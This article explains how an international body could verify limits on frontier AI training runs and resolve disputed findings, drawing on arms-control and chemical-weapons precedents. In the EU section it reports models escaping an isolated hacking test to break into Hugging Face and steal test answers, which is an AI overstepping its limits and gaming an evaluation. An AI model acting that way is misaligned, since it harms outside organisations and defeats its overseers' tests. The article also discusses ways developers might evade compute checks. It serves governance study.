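# Verification bodies for frontier AI training runs and the handling of disputed findings

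## What a verification body for AI training runs would do, and what exists now

A verification body for AI training runs would check whether states or companies keep to agreed limits on training the most capable AI models, and report its findings. As of December 2026, no international body does this. Researchers have drafted agreements that would create one, and the long record of organisations that inspect nuclear material, chemical weapons and armistice lines shows how such bodies behave under strain, much of which comes from disagreement. A state accused of breaking an agreement will usually dispute the accusation, and its allies on the body may vote with it.

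### Training runs and their size

A training run is a computation that sets or changes an AI model's parameters, the stored numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. The developer's software feeds the model some data, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Training also includes the later stages of fine-tuning on a narrower set of data and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters according to the score. If a definition left these stages out, a developer could evade a limit by stopping the first run just short of it and adding capability afterwards.

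The usual measure of a run is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication or one addition. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total as

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 240 billion tokens, therefore takes about 10^22 FLOP.

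Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time gives the same total. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has a rated peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and a week has about 600,000 seconds. At peak speed, 16 H100s, which fill two servers, therefore need about a week for 10^22 FLOP. Real runs often reach less than half of peak speed, which would extend the time to two or three weeks. The largest run for which the research institute Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much. At peak speed, that would take 100,000 H100s eight weeks.

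A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, accept monitoring of it or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. A treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also sets its training limits in FLOP. Fixed thresholds become outdated because the compute used for frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so more runs exceed them each year. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from runs that stay below the threshold.

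### Why chips and data centres make large runs checkable

Nobody can yet examine a finished model and reliably prove to a rival what is going on inside it. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, calls the existing techniques inadequate for this and focuses on hardware instead. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, and suppliers can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see. Chip production is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the Board. An authority that knew where those chips went after leaving the factory would have a fairly short list of places where a very large run could happen.

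The Board described a reporting scheme built on this, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would check for the notification before granting access. Small runs would be exempt.

How well this works depends on the size of the run. A hundred thousand H100s draw more than 100 megawatts once servers and cooling are included, and a site that large is hard to hide. A run near 10^22 FLOP can be done on two servers, which are easy to hide, so a threshold that low would require tracking individual chips. Developers may also be able to split a large run. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train one large model across several distant data centres with little loss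 of efficiency, which would oblige inspectors to cover small sites as well as big ones. Developers can also rent capacity in a country where nobody is checking. Governments already treat this as a problem. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

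"Checkable" therefore means checkable with preparation. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as not verifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Verification is difficult because a state has to show what its chips computed without giving away military or commercial secrets. Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides have inspected, where software can test a claim and release only the answer. Experts disagree widely about verification built into the hardware. The Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the available approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure, and also describes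 the mechanisms as varying in maturity.

A body founded in the next few years would therefore work with partial evidence, so its members could disagree in good faith or in bad faith.

### Evidence, findings and determinations

Accounts of verification often run together three separate acts: gathering evidence, stating what it shows, and deciding that someone has broken the agreement.

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company declares a run of 10^25 FLOP at a site with 40,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the declared run should last about a week. The inspectorate, the verification body's technical staff, collects power readings, network records and a count of the chips as evidence. It learns that the chips worked at that rate for sixty days, long enough for about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspectorate then issues a finding that the site performed between 6 ×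 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and that the network traffic fits training better than it fits answering customers' queries. Establishing guilt requires a determination, which is a formal decision by the council, the smaller political organ, that the inspected party (the company, or the state responsible for it) has broken the agreement.

A member can object at any of these points. It might claim that someone tampered with the power meters. It might accept the readings but insist that the chips were serving customers. Or it might admit that an oversized training run took place but argue that the agreement allowed an exception for, say, medical research. Better instruments would help resolve the first objection and probably the second, but not the third, which is about how to interpret the agreement.

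Separating the finding from its consequences also protects the technical work. If one vote covers both, a government that cannot let its ally be condemned has to vote against the measurement. Separate treatment lets that government dispute the consequences without disputing the measurement.

### Rules for reaching a decision

The terms for voting rules are easiest to compare in a small example. A council with three members, A, B and C, is considering a motion that the inspected party has broken the limit.

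| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple majority | More votes for than against | A and B vote for, C against: the motion passes |
| Qualified majority | A required share of votes above one half | With a three-quarters rule, the same two-to-one vote fails |
| Consensus | Adoption without any member's formal objection | A and B are in favour, C is unhappy but raises no objection: the motion passes |
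| Unanimity | Adoption only if every member votes in favour | A and B vote for, C abstains: the motion fails |
| Veto | A particular member's right to block a decision alone | Only C has a veto; A and B vote for, C against: the motion fails |
| Default outcome | What happens when the body fails to decide | A votes for, B against, C abstains: the run continues, if the agreement says so |

In a three-member body, a two-thirds rule is equivalent to a simple majority when everybody votes, because both require two votes. Consensus and unanimity both let any member block a decision, but consensus treats silence as agreement. A government that would never vote publicly against an ally may still be willing to stay silent and let a decision pass.

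Which side a voting rule favours depends on what happens to the training run while the council is undecided, and negotiators arguing about majorities can easily overlook this. A failed motion to find a violation is not a finding of compliance, so the council may deadlock with too few votes for either. If the agreement lets the run continue until the council decides otherwise, a member can protect the inspected party by blocking a decision. If the run must halt during the dispute, a member can block a decision to stop a competitor's lawful project.

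### The situation in December 2026

The closest existing body to an inspectorate is the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The office supervises companies that offer models on the EU market. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

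The AI Office has so far requested information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office's main case concerns events in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and reported three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

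On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, explained why in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and believed that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. An inspectorate that relies on self-reporting will not learn of incidents that the developer has failed to notice.

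By early December, Bloomberg was reporting that the Commission planned formal investigations, which might not open until January. The Commission's spokesman confirmed only that it had sent requests and was studying the replies, according to Investing.com's summary, *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten*.

The EU case also contains a dispute over determination, although the basic facts are largely admitted. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and specialists cited in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* doubt that the Act covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they begin to apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the specialists are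 right, the Commission has little authority over what a developer does before release, when most training happens.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have less in place. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a China-US AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. It also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a harder problem: if AI agents from one country got into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Either government could give that assurance over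 a hotline, but the hotline would not give the other a way to check it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and none of the reported terms provides for inspections. The next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very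 unlikely for the foreseeable future", but Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes officials in Brussels as interested in a global deal now that the US midterm elections are over.

Some of the demand for verification has come from the people who build the models. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026, opened with 1,134 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the total passed 1,200 within a day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies later endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and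 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports outside experts' explanation that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want a neutral party to confirm that all of them have slowed at once.

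On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* says the body would set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. The scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Six large technology companies had by then signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism. The scientists also conceded to their critics that some of the incidents were "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Their proposal covers how securely developers hold their models, but would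 not give the body a mandate to check the size of training runs.

A body with that mandate would have to be able to act on a true finding that a powerful member dislikes, and it must not act on a false one. These requirements conflict. If the United States or China could block every finding against itself, the body would be useless in the cases that matter most to everyone else. But if a bare majority of hostile members could approve a weak finding, a developer might have to halt a lawful run and open its data centre to rivals, and its government would have a good reason to leave the agreement.

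## Choosing who sits on the body and who judges its evidence

Negotiators first face this conflict when they allocate seats. They can leave the judging to the two main rivals, add a neutral state to break ties, elect a larger council with a professional inspectorate under it, or turn to independent experts and auditors. The choice also affects who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people who gather the evidence, and inspectors who feared for their jobs would produce poor evidence however good the council's voting rules were.

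### Two rivals alone

If the two rivals are the only members, each government can get its evidence from its own people. The INF Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, worked this way. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, as AMC Insights (2026) recounts, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Governments would find this harder to accept at a data centre, because an engineer with access to a training run might learn how to reproduce it, whereas inspectors could not learn how to build a missile by watching trucks.

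The rivals also need somewhere to argue about what their inspectors and satellites have detected. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, set up the Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose. American and Soviet delegations met in private in Geneva. The commission had no neutral chair and no inspectors, and it could adopt only what both governments accepted.

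In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country, facing outward, because a radar deep inland could help to guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government agreed on where the radar was but said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

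The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. The commission discussed the charge without result, and the Soviet government made counter-charges about American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let a group of American congressmen walk around the unfinished site but still conceded nothing. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not tell the Soviet parliament that the radar broke the treaty until October 1989, after his government had agreed to dismantle it.

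The commission did better with smaller matters. In the 1970s the American delegation complained that Soviet forces were running an air-defence radar during missile flights, which might have been a forbidden test, and the activity soon stopped. Private talks suit a government that has been careless or wants to change course without embarrassment, but they have little effect on one that broke the rule deliberately and would rather deny it. The Krasnoyarsk dispute ended because Soviet policy changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, which the commission could not have brought about.

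Krasnoyarsk was also a fairly lucky case. A radar takes years to build and satellites can observe it throughout, so a six-year argument did limited harm. A training run may take only weeks or months, and at the end the developer has the model. Some accused governments also never confess. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. The treaty's commission took up the charge in 2016 and 2017, but Russia never admitted it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

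### A neutral third member

In a three-member body that decides by majority, the neutral member settles every case on which the two rivals disagree. India was the neutral member, alongside Canada and Poland, of the commissions that supervised the 1954 Indochina truce. If decisions must be unanimous, a neutral member only adds a third veto.

Governments may refuse to give a neutral country so much power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising a proposal discussed below, doubts that either the United States or China would be happy to cede a tiebreaking vote to other countries. Each would examine a candidate's alliances, trade and chip suppliers, and few countries would satisfy both. The neutral country would also need staff who can interpret the evidence. If it had no frontier developer, it would probably have to borrow staff from the companies or the two rivals.

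A group of states might withstand the pressure better than one. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to act together and open their markets only to companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency. Control of market access gives countries strong leverage over a company that wants customers, but little over a government that trains a model for its own use. China would also probably not regard Japan or most EU members as neutral, because they are American allies.

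### Inspectors who report and states that judge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has different people gather evidence and judge it. States declare how much material they hold and where, and inspectors check these declarations through on-site measurement and surveillance, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains. The inspectors work for the agency's secretariat, whose staff may not take instructions from any government. If they discover a breach, the agency's statute requires them to report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board, made up of 35 states, decides whether the accused state has failed to comply.

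The outgoing Board chooses some of the new members for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the others by region. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats these regional seats as a precedent for any AI body, which would face the problem of representing the whole world while acknowledging the position of the leading AI powers.

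The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar structure. Its Technical Secretariat carries out inspections, and an Executive Council of 41 states judges the findings. Each region elects a fixed number of council members and must normally give some of its seats to the states with the most significant chemical industries. An AI body could copy this formula and reserve seats for the states with the most AI chips.

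Under this arrangement, a government that wants to protect an ally has to contradict a report that non-voting inspectors have already written. But the inspectors still depend on governments. Under the usual IAEA agreements, a state can refuse an individual inspector, and member states can put pressure on the head of the organisation.

They did so at the OPCW in April 2002, when the United States campaigned to remove the first Director-General, José Bustani, early in his second term. The United States accused him of mismanagement. Bustani attributed the campaign to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which might have complicated American plans for a war. The member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, fewer than half of the states present were enough to remove him. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization,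 which hears staff complaints against international bodies, ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

The difficulty with letting inspectors also judge the evidence is that some of the judgment is political, even when the dispute looks technical. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from them. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government was willing to accept. An AI inspectorate could say that a site had probably exceeded a compute threshold, but it would have no special authority to say how probable a violation must be before a state should halt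 a project worth billions of dollars.

An international inspectorate also needs partners in the host country. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how an AI treaty might fail in China, argues that truly independent regulators are unrealistic there but that competence, transparency and oversight are achievable. IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside two national nuclear bodies that are part of Party-led ministries.

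### MIRI's two drafts

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an agreement with an elected council in September 2025, then replaced that council with the two rivals in November. *Article III* of the September draft, from If Anyone Builds It, describes an International Superintelligence Agency with organs much like the OPCW's. The November draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has a council and a technical body.

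| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and ten elected by region for two years | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| Ordinary decisions | A majority, if 24 hours of seeking consensus fail | Consensus; without it, nothing changes |
| Head of the technical staff | Two thirds of the council appoint or recall | Both members must agree to appoint or recall |
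| Technical decisions | The council approves them by majority | Either member can veto them |
| Verification | The agency's own inspectors | The technical body, with the United States and China each verifying in parallel |
| Other parties | One vote each in a yearly conference, which elects the ten and sets policy | May join the debate if the council selects them |
| Regular budget | All parties contribute | Council members contribute |

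The September council could outvote any country, because its five permanent members have no veto. Ten members make a quorum, and substantive decisions need only a majority of those present and voting, so six votes could be enough. The United States and China would together hold two of the fifteen votes. But the draft bases contributions on the UN's scale, under which they currently pay about 42% of the UN budget, so they would be the largest funders of an agency that could rule against them.

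The November draft bases its choice on the balance of power. Any agreement needs the United States and China, so the draft proposes a structure that both might accept, and it argues that having fewer decision-makers should make the agreement easier to change. The structure is also meant to give each country the assurance it needs while limiting its autonomy as little as possible and without interfering with its intelligence services. The technical body would centralise only the functions that need centralising. The draft cites the INF and START treaties, under which the American and Soviet governments did their own verifying.

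These are good reasons to think the two governments would find the November draft easier to sign, but it is much less clear that the draft would work once one of them accused the other. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the council may serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. If the United States accused China, the arbitrators would be the accuser and the accused, and both would have to agree to any formal determination. The draft's commentary still says that the council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors", meaning the IAEA's. That board has 35 members and takes votes, so the comparison fits the September council much better.

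Other countries lose most from the change. Under the September draft they could vote in the conference, stand for the council, and rely on a common inspectorate. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It provides for continuous on-site checks by this inspectorate, and *Article IX* has it place auditors inside high-risk organisations and compile reports for the council. In the November version the technical body keeps many of these tasks, but it works under two vetoes and shares its information on declared runs with the United States and China. A country without a large intelligence service would struggle to check what the two powers told it. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would have no seat either. The authors suggest that it could accept inspections by special arrangement, as it already does from the IAEA.

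The technical staff also lose some independence under the November draft. In both drafts, the Director-General can change certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts for thirty days. Under the September draft, the Director-General would have needed a majority of the council to keep a stricter limit after that. Under the November draft, either the United States or China could let it lapse. Neither country could dismiss a Director-General alone, since a recall needs consensus, but either could veto the Director-General's decisions.

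The parallel national verification partly makes up for this. Even if the council deadlocks, both governments will have their own evidence and can act on it, so in practice each would judge the other.

### Plan A and the two presidents

Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, relies on the two governments even more openly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) called it "the least bad plan we currently know of" when they announced it in *AI 2040*, which presents the recommendation as a story. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and they make AI research public so that governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits. By 2030 most of the world's countries belong to a consortium that manages AI development, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」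 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

The plan would make chip factories, chip buyers and data centres register with their government and accept inspections. Developers would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and would have to be able to prove they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cryptographic software would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. In the resulting standoff, which the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction", either country could cripple the other's AI industry if it was ready to lose its own.

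In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable. American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban, because safety checks done before release would no longer describe the model in use. The dispute goes up to the American president and Xi Jinping, who bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The authors expect the world to ban practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. National regulators and outside assessors would therefore interpret the evidence, and the two leaders would settle serious disagreements.

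*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is only half an agreement. The essay argues that states sign agreements to limit what they can fight about, citing the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure as an example. A government would hesitate to let a rival switch off its chips if the only earlier step was an argument with no set procedure. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought full transparency would improve on the present situation even if countries had to improvise case by case.

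The critic then compared the plan with nuclear deterrence, which relies on radar stations that can detect a launch. With AI, the alarm would come from experts who often disagree. This is a serious problem for Plan A, because transparency mostly helps with disputes about facts. In the continual-learning episode, both governments know what the company did but disagree about whether it is dangerous. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the related point that outside evaluators can supply knowledge a government lacks, but do not give it legal authority or a procedure for reaching a ruling.

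In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. Such an assembly could plausibly decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision experts have no special right to make. It would still need people to read the power meters and network logs, and some way to make states act on its decisions.

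### Who hires the auditor of an AI company

Several proposals would check companies without waiting for a treaty. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that the development and release of frontier models can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The audit's independence depends largely on who hires the auditor.

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The companies being audited therefore choose and pay the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. She heads a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from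 stricter rules, but her question is fair.

An auditor can also depend on a company for the AI tools it uses. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of AI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI paid for the credits. That does not make METR's findings wrong, but OpenAI was covering a large cost of an investigation into itself, and few non-profits could easily replace the money.

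Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see problems before a model is finished. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has issued an executive order that aims to place independent verifiers in frontier laboratories. A voluntary promise leaves evaluators in a weak position because the company can withdraw its invitation. By contrast, the American inspectors at Votkinsk had a treaty right to stay at the gate, and an international agency would have employed the auditors in MIRI's September draft.

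Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a shared body that would test the most advanced models before release. TechCentral describes it as a version of FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. The AI companies would fund it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them could become a condition of entering the American market.

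Pooled funding would make it harder for one company to punish a tester by cancelling a contract, although the companies together could still cut the body's budget. It is unclear who would choose the independent experts and who could remove them, and TechCentral lists the board's composition among the unresolved questions. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says comparable international standards bodies worked because members faced real consequences for ignoring them. Hassabis wants to cover Chinese models but does not explain how an American body would compel Chinese companies to submit them. Because the body would examine models shortly before release, it might not detect an oversized training run until the run was over.

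Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. Such an agency would be independent of the companies but dependent on the government. The existing American centre for AI testing shows the risk of that dependence. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026). The EU's AI Act divides the work slightly more by adding a scientific panel of experts, independent of AI companies, who can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission selects the experts and decides what to do about their alerts.

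American states are trying to control who may act as a verifier. California's lawmakers passed SB 813, which Stan describes as a measure to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A second California bill, AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 is another such measure. Certification can keep out incompetent firms, and a state that can revoke a certificate has some power over dishonest ones. But if a company can choose any certified firm and pay it directly, those firms still have a reason to please their customers.

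An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors would be more truthful if the companies they check did not choose and pay them. Factories there had to hire and pay outside auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), worked with the state regulator to change the terms for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

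A central fund would be easy to copy for AI, since a few rich companies could pay a levy. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations can audit a frontier training run and some of them already work with the companies. Repeat measurements would require a second team with access to the same logs and hardware, so the law or treaty would have to grant that access before a dispute began.

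## Approving training runs and inspections when a party objects

A treaty can grant inspectors access in advance and still leave someone to decide, each time, whether they may go in. Much then depends on what happens if the members reach no decision. Some treaties use what negotiators call a red-light procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it, while others use a green-light procedure, in which it waits until enough members vote to start it.

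Whether a vote is needed to stop an inspection or to start one can matter more than the size of the majority required. If an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it, the accused state needs 31 votes. If three quarters must vote to start it, the accused state only has to keep 11 members from voting yes, and some of those will abstain without much persuasion.

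### Chemical weapons: the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW carries out, has a red-light procedure. Any member state may request a challenge inspection, which is a non-routine inspection of a suspected site anywhere on another member's territory. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request names the site and the suspected breach, and preparations begin.

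The council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. To stop it, three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Because the threshold is based on all members, abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection go ahead.

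The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out how long the state can then delay them. If the state disputes the boundary of an undeclared site, it can propose a wider one, but it must bring the inspectors there within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours, the state's boundary stands. By that point, 108 hours after the inspectors' arrival, the state must also let them into the area that the accuser named. A state that uses every delay can keep them out for about five days after it first hears of the request.

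Once inside, the inspectors negotiate what they may see, an arrangement called "managed access". The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off devices that display data. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons. This is workable at a chemical plant, where inspectors can take samples of air, soil and waste water. In a data centre, the computers hold most of the evidence, so an AI agreement that copied these rules would let the operator switch off much of what the inspectors came to see.

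A War on the Rocks article proposes a stricter requirement, "filterability", for any monitoring of AI computation. Evidence about compliance would have to be separable from surrounding secrets, and the inspected party would be able to check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. The article concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

The convention's rules on exit checks would also need to change. Inspectors may check goods vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. That concession is reasonable when inspectors are looking for a tank of nerve agent, but a finished AI model can fit on a storage drive in an employee's pocket.

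### Why governments have not used the procedure

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although the voting rule makes it very hard to block one. Some observers take this as a sign that the procedure deters cheating. A state that could face inspectors within days has a reason not to cheat, or at least to answer questions privately. The convention encourages private answers by giving a state ten days to respond when another asks it to clarify something suspicious.

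Deterrence is difficult to test because a violation that never happened leaves no record. But the United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention for years, and it has not asked to inspect a site in either country.

The risks to the accuser probably explain more. After five days' warning, the accused state may have moved a small stock of chemicals, and a report that inspectors found nothing would help it. The accuser has to explain its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. The accused state may demand an inspection in return. If the council later decides the request was an abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

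Governments have also found less confrontational methods than challenge inspections. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to collect and analyse samples in England, and did not request an inspection in Russia. When chemical attacks were reported in Syria, the OPCW's Director-General set up a fact-finding mission. The longer governments avoid challenge inspections, the more dramatic an accusation the first request would be.

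The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons avoided this problem by making short-notice inspections routine. Each side could inspect the other's declared sites up to a yearly quota, which was as high as 18 under the last of these treaties, without accusing anyone or asking a council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. The quotas did not give either side free access to undeclared sites, where a government would be most likely to hide something.

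### The nuclear test ban: thirty votes to begin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a green-light procedure, but governments have never used it because the treaty is still not in force. Several states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, including the United States and China, have not done so.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that suspects a secret test may base its request for an inspection on the treaty's network of monitoring stations, its national intelligence, or both. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to exclude national intelligence because countries with more satellites could use it selectively. The United States insisted on keeping it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty. An AI agreement would face the same complaint, since few countries could find another's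 hidden data centre.

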